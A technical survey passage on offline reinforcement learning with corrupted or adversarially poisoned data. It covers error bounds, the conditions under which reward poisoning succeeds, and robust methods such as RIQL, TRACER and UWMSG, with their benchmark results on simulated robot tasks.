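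Since $\xi$ cannot exceed $1/d$, the bound for full coverage is at best $dH^3\epsilon$. This matches the lower bound in $d$ and $\epsilon$ but is larger by a factor of $H^2$, or 10,000 for a task of 100 steps. No policy can lose more than $H$, so with 10 features and 100 steps, the bound is informative only for corruption rates below about 1 in 100,000, ignoring constants. The theory therefore shows what makes corruption harmful, but it can't be used to predict scores at the corruption rates used in experiments.

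Under partial coverage, the penalty for a state-action pair in the tabular case is roughly $H\sqrt{\epsilon/\nu(s,a)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the corruption rate and $\nu(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the data. At a corruption rate of 1 per cent, a pair with a quarter of the records receives a penalty of $0.2H$. If a pair has only 1 per cent of the records, an adversary could have rewritten all of them. Its penalty is $H$, which cancels any value it could have, so the learner avoids it.

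The bound for partial coverage grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ instead of $\epsilon$. At a corruption rate of 1 in 10,000, $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is 0.01, which is a hundred times larger than $\epsilon$. Researchers do not know whether this difference is unavoidable. In a simulation with three features, Zhang and colleagues compared their penalty with an older one proportional to $\epsilon$. The older penalty was close to the largest possible error when coverage was good but grew rapidly when it was poor. Theirs stayed bounded but was too large under good coverage, so they suspect that a better penalty could tighten the result. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) obtains an error proportional to the amount of corruption by giving uncertain records less weight, but its final bound again assumes a well-explored dataset.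 *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) obtains bounds for several agents that grow nearly in proportion to $\epsilon$ under full coverage and with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ under weaker coverage.

A square root can also arise from rare, very large rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) constructs two problems whose values differ by about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ but whose corrupted rewards look identical. Each problem has only one state and one action, so coverage cannot be the cause. Corruption at rate $\epsilon$ can hide only outcomes with a total probability of about $\epsilon$, so the hidden rewards must be as large as $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to produce this difference. At a rate of 1 per cent, for example, a reward of 10 that occurs once in 100 times changes the average by 0.1.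 Zhang and colleagues exclude such rewards by assuming that extreme noise is very unlikely.

### Learning without knowing the corruption rate

The penalty for partial coverage contains $\epsilon$, and Zhang and colleagues prove that some such knowledge is necessary. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 records of two actions, and 1,000 of them show the first action. Its average recorded reward is 0.75, and the other action's is 0.5. Two explanations fit equally well:

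- The data are clean, and the first action is better.
- The first action's true average is 0.25, and an adversary changed 500 of its rewards from 0 to 1. This is a corruption rate of 5 per cent.

A learner that finds the best policy whenever its data are clean must choose the first action. If the second explanation is true, it receives 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the first action makes up only 5 per cent of the data, the same corruption rate can make it appear to give 1 when it always gives 0. The loss then rises to 0.5, even though the better action has ample data.

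The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious learner that assumes a corruption rate of 5 per cent and avoids the rare action. If the data are clean, this learner misses the better action. A practitioner who doesn't know the corruption rate has to decide whether it would be worse to avoid the rare action when the data are clean or to take it when they are corrupted.

In robust mean estimation, by contrast, Kamath notes that knowing the corruption rate usually matters little. An online learner, unlike an offline one, can try the rare action more often, which prevents the adversary from concentrating its whole budget on a few records.

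### Many features, few of them relevant

These bounds become useless when there are more features than samples. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which only $s$ of the $d$ features affect rewards and transitions, but the learner doesn't know which ones. The adversary may alter a fraction $\epsilon$ of whole trajectories.

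With full coverage, value iteration still works if its regression method favours solutions with few nonzero weights. The loss from corruption is of order $H^3 s\sqrt{\epsilon}/\xi$, and $d$ enters only logarithmically, in the sampling error. The square root comes from the efficient regression method, which Tran and colleagues suspect is not the best possible.

With partial coverage, the standard analysis of value iteration fails because of the pessimistic penalty. Value iteration computes the Q function, then chooses the highest-valued action in each state. That choice favours overestimated actions, so the proof requires a penalty large enough to prevent overestimation at every state-action pair separately. The right penalty depends on which features have wrong weights. At most $2s$ do, but the learner doesn't know which, so it must assume the worst set of $2s$ features for each pair.

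Suppose there are 100 features, each switched on with probability one half, and $s = 5$. In a fixed set of 10 features, an average of 5 are switched on at each pair. If the learner may pick a different set for every pair, it can almost always find 10 that are switched on. Tran and colleagues show that this adds about $s/\lambda$ to one term of the penalty, where $\lambda$ is a small constant that usually shrinks as the dataset grows, so the excess can grow with more data. In this example, though, the term is only about twice its ideal size, and the ideal also grows as $\lambda$ shrinks. Their argument shows that the usual proof gives no useful guarantee, but not that the algorithm itself must learn a bad policy.

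Actor-critic methods avoid the problem by changing the order of the steps. Tran and colleagues first fix the actor, which is the current policy, and then use the critic to estimate its value. The critic selects the estimate with the lowest value at the starting state, among those that are consistent with the robust regression and use at most $s$ features. Because the policy cannot shift towards the critic's errors during evaluation, the estimate only has to be pessimistic about the policy's total value. The actor then raises the probability of actions with higher estimated values, and the two steps repeat.

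The resulting loss from corruption is of order $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s\epsilon}$, where $\kappa$ measures coverage of the best policy on small sets of features. On the same scale, the bound of Zhang and colleagues has $\sqrt{d}$ in place of $\sqrt{s}$, so with 10 relevant features ($s$) out of 10,000 ($d$), the new bound is about 32 times smaller. The regression method behind this result is too slow for large problems. With a faster method, the loss grows with $\epsilon^{1/4}$ instead of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. At a corruption rate of 1 per cent, that factor is 0.32 instead of 0.1. Even with the faster method, limiting the critic to $s$ features leaves a search problem for which Tran and colleagues know no efficient algorithm.

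### When reward poisoning can succeed

The lower bound describes the worst problem an adversary could find, but some problems are much harder to attack. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a linear problem can be attacked. The attacker wants a learner that trains online for $T$ episodes to follow a particular target policy. An attack succeeds if, as $T$ grows, the share of episodes in which the learner departs from the target and the average change to the rewards per episode both fall towards zero.

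The test is a convex quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. It searches for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger$ of limited size that meet two conditions in every state the target policy visits:

- The target action has a higher Q value than every other action, by a margin $m$.
- The reward for the target action stays the same.

The program maximises $m$, and the attack is feasible if and only if the maximum is positive. The condition on the target action's reward limits how much the attacker has to change, because no changes are needed once the learner follows the target policy.

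A one-step example shows how shared features can block an attack. Suppose the only feature is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for a better action. With $\theta = 0.8$, their rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. Keeping the target's reward at 0.4 fixes $\theta^\dagger$ at 0.8. The better action's reward then stays at 0.8, so the attack is impossible. If each action had its own feature, the attacker could lower the better action's reward without affecting the target's.

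Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, using neural networks to learn approximately linear features. For each task, they collected 100 learned versions that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust.

| Task | Attack reached its goal in vulnerable versions | Attack failed in robust versions |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 100% | 91% |
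| Mountain car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The same task could fall into either class because the learned features differed between training runs. The test therefore describes a particular set of features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues make no guarantee for the original task.

The result doesn't transfer directly to a fixed dataset. An offline learner never starts to follow the target policy during training, so the attacker can't save effort that way, and every record it changes counts toward the total corruption. Shared features probably play the same role offline, because when records of one action also carry information about another, it is harder for the attacker to isolate a single action the way it does in the lower-bound construction.

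### What changes with neural networks

The lower bound and the result on unknown corruption rates apply to every algorithm, including neural networks, because the datasets in those proofs do not contain enough information to identify the better policy. The positive guarantees depend on assumptions that deep offline learners usually don't meet:

- **Fixed features.** The theory assumes that the learner knows $\phi$ in advance. A neural network learns its features from the dataset, so false records can distort the features as well as the weights. Treating the last layer as the feature map does not rescue the guarantee. With 256 units, $d\epsilon$ reaches 1 at a corruption rate of only 0.4 per cent.
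- **Representable targets.** In a linear problem, every regression target has an expected value that the model can represent exactly. Ye, Yang and colleagues assume a similar property, called completeness, for more general function classes. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, avoid it by learning the transition probabilities instead of a Q function, but they assume that the true model is among the candidates and that the rewards are known.
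- **Reliable robust regression.** R-LSVI needs a regression method with a proven error bound. Training a deep network with a robust loss does not generally come with such a bound.
- **Sufficient coverage.** Even clean data can be inadequate when judged by a network's own features. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) used features from networks trained on the same task and still found that errors grew substantially, unless the policy stayed very close to the data.
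- **Independent records.** Zhang and colleagues assume that each clean transition is a separate random draw. Consecutive transitions from a real robot are strongly related.

Theory aimed at practical algorithms also has gaps. Yang and colleagues, for example, bound the effect of corruption on IQL but assume that the algorithm has already found the optimal value function, and learning that function is the step that false next states disrupt most. Certificates for individual trained agents do not rely on the linear model, but each covers only a stated amount of corruption.

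## Learning value functions that resist corrupted data

Because no regression method for deep networks is provably robust, several groups have modified ordinary temporal-difference learning. Their methods keep the Q function and its targets but limit how far a suspect record can move the estimates.

### Giving less weight to uncertain records

Ye and colleagues divide each record's squared error by a number that grows with the learner's uncertainty about that record's state and action. In the one-step case, the learner sees an outcome $y_i$ for each state-action pair $z_i$ and fits a function $f$ by minimising

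$$\sum_i \frac{(f(z_i)-y_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \max\Big(1, \frac{u_i}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad u_i = \sup_{f,f'} \frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_j (f(z_j)-f'(z_j))^2/\sigma_j^2}}.$$

The uncertainty $u_i$ is high when two candidate functions can differ widely at $z_i$ but still nearly agree across the dataset. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the fraction finite, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives uncertain records less weight.

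Each weight depends on all the others, so the algorithm starts with every $\sigma_i^2$ at 1 and recomputes them in rounds. If each pair has its own value in a table and $\lambda$ is ignored, $u_i$ is 1 divided by the square root of the pair's weighted number of records. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a pair with 100 records has an uncertainty of 0.1 and keeps its full weight. A pair with four records has an uncertainty of 0.5, so its $\sigma_i^2$ rises to 5 in the first round. The four records then count as 0.8 of a record, which raises the uncertainty again, and $\sigma_i^2$ rises to about 11 in the second round and 17 in the third. The algorithm stops after the first round in which no $\sigma_i^2$ more than doubles, which is the third round here. Each of the four records ends up with about a seventeenth of its original weight.

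These weights depend only on the state and action, so they cannot separate a false reward from a true one. In the table, all four records have the same weight, so their average doesn't change. But when pairs share features, the weights limit how far false records of a rare pair can shift the values of other pairs. The learner also subtracts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty, which for the rare pair rises from 0.5 to about 2, so the policy tends to avoid that pair. Both effects help against an adversary who concentrates on rare pairs, as in the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues.

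For the guarantee, Ye and colleagues scale the rewards so that no return exceeds 1. They measure corruption by $\zeta$, the sum over all records of how far corruption shifts the expected target, so one large change can count as much as many small ones. With $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the loss is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln \mathcal{N}}{C\,n}} + \frac{\zeta}{C\,n},$$

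where $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the function class and $C$ measures how thoroughly the data explore it. In a well-explored linear problem with $d$ features, $C$ is of order $1/d$ and the second term becomes $d\zeta/n$. Ye and colleagues also prove that no algorithm for linear problems can guarantee a smaller corruption term, even if it knows $\zeta$.

If $\zeta$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, corruption adds no more to the error bound than ordinary sampling error does, but if $\zeta$ grows in proportion to the dataset, the corruption term never shrinks. With 10 features and a $\zeta/n$ of 0.01, that term is about a tenth of the highest possible return, ignoring constants. At 0.1 it equals the highest possible return, so the bound is uninformative. Setting $\alpha$ as the theory prescribes also requires knowing $\zeta$, but Ye and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ by hand in their experiments.

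A search over all pairs of neural networks is impossible, so their practical algorithm, UWMSG, measures uncertainty by the disagreement among ten Q networks:

$$\sigma^2(s,a) = \max\big(\text{standard deviation of } Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_{10}(s,a),\; 1\big).$$

If the networks' estimates for a record have a standard deviation of 20, that record gets a twentieth of the weight of one whose estimates nearly match. Unlike the theoretical weights, these weights can respond to false rewards and next states, because conflicting targets may make the networks' estimates differ. The rest of the algorithm comes from MSG, the pessimistic ensemble method. Each network computes targets from its own estimates, and the policy maximises a cautious combination of all ten networks' estimates.

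Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG with false rewards and false next states on three robots. Its average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for MSG and 630 for EDAC. The halfcheetah dominates these averages because its returns are much larger than those of the other two robots. Without it, UWMSG averaged 1,583 and MSG 1,037, which reduces UWMSG's lead over MSG from 104 per cent to 53 per cent.

UWMSG did less well in later tests by Yang and colleagues. Its normalised score on the hopper task was 19 when random noise was added to the next states. Ye and colleagues report a return of 2,116 for this kind of corruption, which corresponds to a normalised score of about 66. Different datasets or corruption settings may explain the gap. Yang and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty estimates are unstable. The networks used to estimate uncertainty are trained on the same corrupted records, so badly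 corrupted data can distort the weights given to records as well as the value estimates.

### The three losses of implicit Q-learning

Yang and colleagues built their own method, Robust IQL or RIQL, on implicit Q-learning because its weighted imitation already resists several kinds of corruption. IQL trains a Q function, a baseline $V$ and a policy with three losses:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big],$$

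$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\big],$$

$$L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

The first loss uses $V(s')$ in its target rather than the value of an action the policy proposes, so IQL never has to evaluate an action missing from the data. The second loss uses $L$, the lopsided squared error of expectile regression. If a state has two equally common actions worth 200 and 300, their mean is 250, but with $\tau = 0.7$ the loss is lowest at $V = 270$. The third is the weighted imitation loss.

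In most of their experiments, Yang and colleagues use a policy that outputs a single action, which turns the third loss into a weighted squared error between the recorded action and the policy's action. IQL was generally more robust to corruption with this kind of policy than with the usual Gaussian policy.

### Normalising the observations

RIQL first rescales every coordinate of the states and next states by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It computes both figures from all states and next states together:

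$$\mu = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (s_i + s'_i), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \big[(s_i-\mu)^2 + (s'_i-\mu)^2\big].$$

Earlier work on clean data found little benefit from this step, but the step improved IQL in most settings with corrupted data, perhaps because it prevents coordinates with large values from dominating.

The mean and standard deviation are computed from corrupted data, but the corruption in the standard protocol distorts them only slightly. Uniform noise of up to one standard deviation in 30 per cent of the states raises their variance by 10 per cent. The next states remain intact, so the pooled standard deviation grows by only about 2.5 per cent. A few enormous sensor readings could distort both statistics far more, but the standard protocol doesn't test for them.

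### Capping the effect of outliers

To limit the effect of heavy-tailed targets, RIQL replaces the squared error in $L_Q$ with a Huber loss:

$$l_\delta(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & \text{if } |x| \le \delta,\\[2mm] |x| - \dfrac{\delta}{2} & \text{if } |x| > \delta.\end{cases}$$

The slope of this loss determines how strongly a record pulls on the estimate. It is $x/\delta$ for small errors and never exceeds 1.

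Suppose ten records describe the same state and action. Nine have a target of 250, and the tenth has a target of 100 because its next state is false. Squared error leads to the mean, 235. With $\delta = 1$, the false record pulls downwards with a force of 1, and each of the nine true ones pulls upwards with a force equal to its error. The forces balance when the estimate is one ninth below 250. With more false records, the cap continues to work until they outnumber the true ones:

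| False records out of ten | Squared error | Huber loss, $\delta = 30$ | Huber loss, $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 235 | 246.7 | 249.9 |
| 3 | 205 | 237.1 | 249.6 |
| 6 | 160 | 120.0 | 100.7 |

With six false records, the Huber loss does worse than squared error because its estimate settles near the majority. A small $\delta$ makes the estimate behave like a median, so it can also miss real but rare failures.

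Yang and colleagues prove that Huber regression converges to the correct targets as the dataset grows, even when the errors are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. The proof assumes that the errors average zero for every state and action, so it doesn't cover corruption that shifts the average in one direction. In the example, the one false record lowers the average by 15.

### Using a quantile of several Q networks

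IQL normally takes the lower of two Q estimates as a precaution, but this does harm when corrupted next states keep the two networks' estimates apart. RIQL trains $K$ networks, sorts their estimates from lowest to highest and takes the value at position $\alpha(K-1)+1$, interpolating where necessary. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in UWMSG.) If five networks give 180, 230, 240, 245 and 250, RIQL uses 200 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 230 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 240 at $\alpha = 0.5$. With two networks and $\alpha = 0$, it uses the lower estimate, as IQL does.

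Yang and colleagues found that the gap between the average estimate and this quantile was larger for corrupted records than for clean ones. The quantile replaces $Q$ both when RIQL fits $V$ and when it weights actions for the policy. With $\beta = 3$ and $V$ unchanged, lowering a record's estimate by 0.5 reduces its weight to 22 per cent of its previous value. Ordinary offline pessimism lowers the value of actions outside the dataset, but this penalty acts on recorded actions whose estimates differ widely across the networks.

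The setting $\alpha$ can make RIQL either more or less cautious than IQL. If five networks have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, RIQL's quantile lies on average $0.90\sigma$ below the truth at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $0.50\sigma$ below it at $\alpha = 0.25$. IQL takes the lower of two networks, which lies on average $0.56\sigma$ below. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the quantile equals the truth on average, and Yang and colleagues chose this value for the hopper with false next states, where IQL's estimates had kept falling.

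These additions cost little time. RIQL needs 9.2 seconds for 1,000 training steps, compared with 8.7 for IQL and 14.1 for EDAC.

### How well RIQL works

On the medium-replay datasets for halfcheetah, walker2d and hopper, RIQL averaged 60.0 with random corruption and 56.2 with adversarial corruption under the standard protocol, while IQL averaged 43.6 and 33.1.

| Method | Corruption | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Average |
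|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWMSG | Random | 5.0 | 65.7 | 55.6 | 9.6 | 34.0 |
| IQL | Random | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 |
| RIQL | Random | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| UWMSG | Adversarial | 8.3 | 26.9 | 40.1 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| IQL | Adversarial | 34.4 | 31.0 | 57.8 | 9.3 | 33.1 |
| RIQL | Adversarial | 52.2 | 53.8 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 56.2 |

About three fifths of RIQL's gain under random corruption, and about half under adversarial corruption, comes from cases where the next states are corrupted. The published percentages imply that RIQL scores about 72 on clean data, compared with about 63 for IQL. Roughly half of its lead over IQL under random corruption may therefore come from learning better in general.

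In their ablation on walker2d and hopper, Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time, with all four elements corrupted at a rate of 20 per cent each. Every removal lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. When they corrupted one element at a time, normalisation helped with all four. The Huber loss mattered more for false rewards and next states, and the quantile mattered more for false states and actions.

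None of RIQL's three components protects the actions that the policy learns to imitate. When Yang and colleagues doubled the scale of adversarial action corruption to 2, RIQL's score fell from 66.1 to 7.9 on walker2d and from 63.6 to 23.8 on hopper. A corrupted record pairs a poor action with the reward and next state that a better action produced. The target looks normal, so the Huber loss does not limit the record's effect. The Q function learns to value the poor action, and the policy copies it.

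RIQL also helped on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. With 20 per cent of the records corrupted, RIQL averaged 34.5 over four datasets, IQL averaged 19.4, and behaviour cloning scored 0. The difference between RIQL and IQL was greatest for false rewards, where RIQL scored 33.0 and IQL scored 5.6. A random reward between −30 and 30 is far more disruptive in a task whose true rewards are small and rare.

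### What the theorem about IQL guarantees

Yang and colleagues also give a bound on the performance that IQL loses by learning from corrupted data instead of clean data. It applies to IQL without RIQL's additions:

$$V_{\text{clean}} - V_{\text{corrupted}} \;\le\; \text{imitation errors} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

The imitation errors measure how closely each policy fits its training labels, and usually shrink with more data. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $M$ reflects coverage. For each record, the corruption level $\zeta$ adds twice the largest possible shift in the record's target and the logarithm of how much corruption distorts the frequency of actions in its state. This differs from the corruption level Ye and colleagues use.

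If $R_{\max} = M = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\zeta/N = 0.3$, so that each record contributes 0.3 to $\zeta$ on average, the corruption term is $20{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.3}$, or about 11,000. No return can exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and the corruption term falls below 100 only when $\zeta/N$ is less than 0.000025.

Even 0.3 is a generous assumption for false next states. $\zeta$ is defined over every value function with values between 0 and 100, including functions that jump from one extreme to the other between neighbouring states. In a deterministic environment, a next state that is wrong by any amount can therefore count as a shift of 100, which adds 200 to $\zeta$. One such record makes the corruption term about 446 in a dataset of 402,000 transitions, the size of the largest medium-replay dataset.

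The bound is more tolerant of distorted actions. A hundredfold change in how often an action appears adds only 4.6 per record. But if the corrupted data contain an action in a state where the true behaviour policy would never take it, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL is robust because the corruption term vanishes when the cumulative corruption $\zeta$ grows more slowly than the dataset size $N$. A fault that affected only the first week of recording would meet this condition as clean data accumulate. A logger that always corrupts 1 per cent of its entries would not, nor would the standard protocol, which corrupts a fixed 30 per cent. The proof also takes the optimal value function as given. The case for RIQL therefore rests on its good experimental scores, and the theorem adds little support at the corruption rates tested.

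### Learning a distribution of returns

TRACER, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, keeps RIQL's Huber loss, ensemble and weighted imitation but learns a distribution of possible returns for each record. A single estimate of 200 could mean that all the targets are close to 200, or that half are near 100 and half near 300. The distribution distinguishes these two cases, and a wide distribution may be a sign of corruption.

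Each of TRACER's five networks produces 32 sampled returns at different quantile levels. For a level $\tau$ and an error $x$ (the target minus the estimate), the loss is

$$|\tau - \mathbf{1}(x<0)|\; l_\delta(x).$$

At a quantile level of 0.9, the loss penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the output ends up near a value that about 90 per cent of the returns fall below.

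TRACER then treats the distribution $D$ as an unknown quantity and the recorded states, actions and rewards as evidence about it. This is the Bayesian part of the method. Three extra networks each predict one element from the others and from $D$. One part of the loss keeps their predictions $\hat s$, $\hat a$ and $\hat r$ close to the records. Another part substitutes each prediction for the recorded element and penalises any change in the value distribution:

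$$l_\delta\big(D(s,a,r), D_\theta(\hat s,a,r)\big) + l_\delta\big(D(s,a,r), D_\theta(s,\hat a,r)\big) + l_\delta\big(D(s,a,r), D_\theta(s,a,\hat r)\big).$$

If the dataset gives a reward of −20 where the state and action suggest 3, the distribution must fit both. The derivation reverses a term that measures the distance between two distributions, because the true data distributions are unknown. The result is a generalised form of Bayesian inference rather than an exact calculation.

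Finally, TRACER computes the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of each record's distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and multiplies the record's Bayesian loss by $1/\exp(\mathcal{H})$. Raising the entropy by 1 reduces this weight to 37 per cent of its former value. TRACER estimates $\mathcal{H}$ from the gaps between neighbouring sampled returns. For evenly spaced quantile levels, the estimate is roughly proportional to the distance between the lowest and highest samples.

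To check whether entropy identifies corrupted records, Yang, Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted records. The number of batches in which the corrupted records had the higher average entropy tended to rise during training, with fluctuations. However, averages over 32 records are much easier to separate than single records. If the two groups' entropies were normally distributed and their means differed by half a standard deviation, comparing batch averages would correctly identify the corrupted group 98 per cent of the time, but comparing one corrupted record with one clean record would be right only 64 per cent of the time.

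When one element was corrupted at a time, TRACER scored only slightly higher than RIQL, at 61.1 against 60.0 for random corruption and 58.1 against 56.2 for adversarial corruption. TRACER led by more when all four elements were corrupted, averaging 24.5 against 20.3 for RIQL and 18.3 for IQL. RIQL's large advantage over IQL almost disappeared in this setting. On walker2d with adversarial corruption of all four elements, RIQL scored below IQL, at 9.2 against 16.6.

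A test on the hopper with random corruption of all four elements shows how performance changes with the corruption rate:

| Corruption rate for each element | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records with at least one false element | 34% | 59% | 76% | 87% | 94% |
| RIQL | 43.9 | 55.9 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 15.6 |
| TRACER | 79.6 | 64.0 | 28.8 | 25.9 | 19.7 |

Both methods' scores fall sharply between 20 and 30 per cent corruption. Behaviour cloning scored 18.5 at 30 per cent, so most of the benefit of learning values is gone at that level. RIQL probably scored higher at 20 per cent than at 10 by chance, since its scores varied widely between runs.

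The gap between the two methods was much wider on a hopper dataset that mixes expert and medium-quality behaviour. With all four elements randomly corrupted, TRACER scored 55.5 and RIQL 3.9. TRACER takes about twice as long to train, at 19.4 seconds for 1,000 steps.

### Looking for flatter solutions

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, leave the losses alone and change the optimiser. They suggest that corrupted data lead training into sharp minima, where a small change in the network's parameters $\theta$ raises the loss steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation takes two steps for each update. It first moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

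$$\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert}.$$

It then updates the original $\theta$ using the gradient at $\theta'$. If two minima have the same loss but one is surrounded by much higher values, this procedure favours the other.

Xu and Chen apply it only to the baseline network $V$. In a test with RIQL on the halfcheetah, this raised the average score from 26.0 to 29.0, while applying it to the policy or the Q networks alone lowered the score to about 23. Their main experiments use the three usual robots and corrupt either the states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards.

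| Method | Random, standard optimiser | Random, sharpness-aware | Adversarial, standard optimiser | Adversarial, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| RIQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

Much of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption comes from one case, hopper with mixed corruption, where the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a standard deviation of 28 over three runs. Some of RIQL's scores fell, including those on the same hopper task (from 60.4 to 49.8) and on walker2d with random mixed corruption (from 26.9 to 19.6). Xu and Chen do not report scores on clean data, so the optimiser may improve IQL in general, whether or not corruption causes sharp minima.

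### Continuing to learn online

Corrupted data produces heavy-tailed policies, which slow an agent's learning if it continues training online. RIQL makes this problem worse, according to He and colleagues. Its Huber loss protects the Q function from outliers, but its policy on the hopper had heavier tails than IQL's.

Their method, RPEX, builds on policy expansion, which freezes the offline policy and trains a second policy online. At each step both propose an action, and the agent chooses between them at random, with higher probabilities for higher Q values. RPEX adds a term to the score of each proposal $a_i$:

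$$P(i) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{Q(s,a_i)}{\alpha}\Big) + \kappa\,w_i, \qquad w_i = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{Q(s,a_i)-V(s)}{\pi_i(a_i \mid s)},\, -10{,}000,\, 100\Big).$$

Dividing by the action's probability penalises a bad action more if its own policy rarely chooses it. Suppose the exponential terms of two proposals are 3 and 2, and $\kappa = 0.01$. The first action is better than the baseline by 1 and has a probability density of 0.5, so $w = 2$ and its score rises to 3.02. The second is worse than the baseline by 1 and has a density of 0.01, so $w = -100$ and its score falls to 1. The chance of taking the second action drops from 40 to 25 per cent. A larger penalty could make the score negative, which an implementation has to handle separately.

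The experiments corrupted both the offline dataset and the stored records of new experience, but the agent received true observations. He and colleagues report that RPEX improved performance by about 13.6 per cent over plain policy expansion. The correction still relies on $Q$ and $V$, so if these are badly wrong, it can suppress a good action that the policy rarely takes.

### Settings chosen for each attack

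Yang and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for RIQL, covering two ensemble sizes, three quantiles and four Huber thresholds, and selected one for each pairing of robot and kind of corruption. Under adversarial reward corruption, for example, the threshold $\delta$ was 3 for walker2d and 0.1 for hopper. IQL's two main settings stayed the same throughout. Someone with a real corrupted dataset would not know which element was corrupted, and usually could not compare 24 agents in a clean environment.

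This kind of search can also exaggerate a method's performance. If all 24 combinations were equally good and each average score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would still appear about 6 points better than it was. The published scores would have this bias if they came from the same runs as the search.

Xu and Chen partly checked these results by rerunning both methods with the settings from RIQL's published code. With random noise in the states, RIQL averaged 33.5 and IQL 34.7, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 39.4 for RIQL and 33.5 for IQL. RIQL kept a clear lead under adversarial corruption. Neither set of tests included false next states, where RIQL's advantage had been greatest.

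Some evidence suggests that one setting could work against several attacks. With all four elements corrupted on walker2d and hopper, five networks and a threshold of 1 performed best or nearly best. A threshold of 0.1 brought RIQL closest to ordinary IQL. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the loss resembling squared error at small thresholds, but their formula makes the loss nearly linear there, so the cause remains unclear.

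TRACER used the same ensemble size, quantile and threshold in 12 of its 15 tests with random corruption on the three robots, though its settings varied more under adversarial corruption. It too can be sensitive to the threshold. On the hopper with adversarial rewards, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.01 raised its score from 51.3 to 82.2, averaged over two runs.

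## Sequence models and repair of the dataset

RIQL, TRACER and UWMSG are designed to keep a Q function accurate when some of its training data is false. Sequence models learn a policy directly from recorded histories, without a Q function. Repair methods replace suspect entries in the dataset with better estimates, and they work with either kind of learner.

### Decision Transformer

The best-known sequence model comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict which action the recorded agent took, given the recent history and the amount of reward still to come. Each trajectory becomes a sequence

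$$(R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots), \qquad R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

The return-to-go $R_t$ is the undiscounted sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode. If a hopper earns a reward of 3 at each of 1,000 steps, its return-to-go is 3,000 at the first step, 2,997 at the second and 3 at the last.

The network receives the last $K$ steps as $3K$ separate inputs. A linear layer turns each input into a vector, called an embedding, and a second learned vector marks the time step. When the network predicts an action, it can use everything earlier in the sequence but nothing later. Training minimises the squared error of the predicted actions:

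$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} \big\lVert \pi_\theta(\text{history}, R_t, s_t) - a_t \big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Nobody knows a deployed agent's future rewards, so the operator sets a target return instead, such as 3,000. The program then subtracts each step's reward from the target. A high target makes the network imitate the better trajectories. On clean medium-replay data for the hopper, Decision Transformer scored 82.7 and behaviour cloning 27.6. In most tasks, Decision Transformer did about as well as cloning only the best part of the data, with the size of that part chosen by testing agents in the environment.

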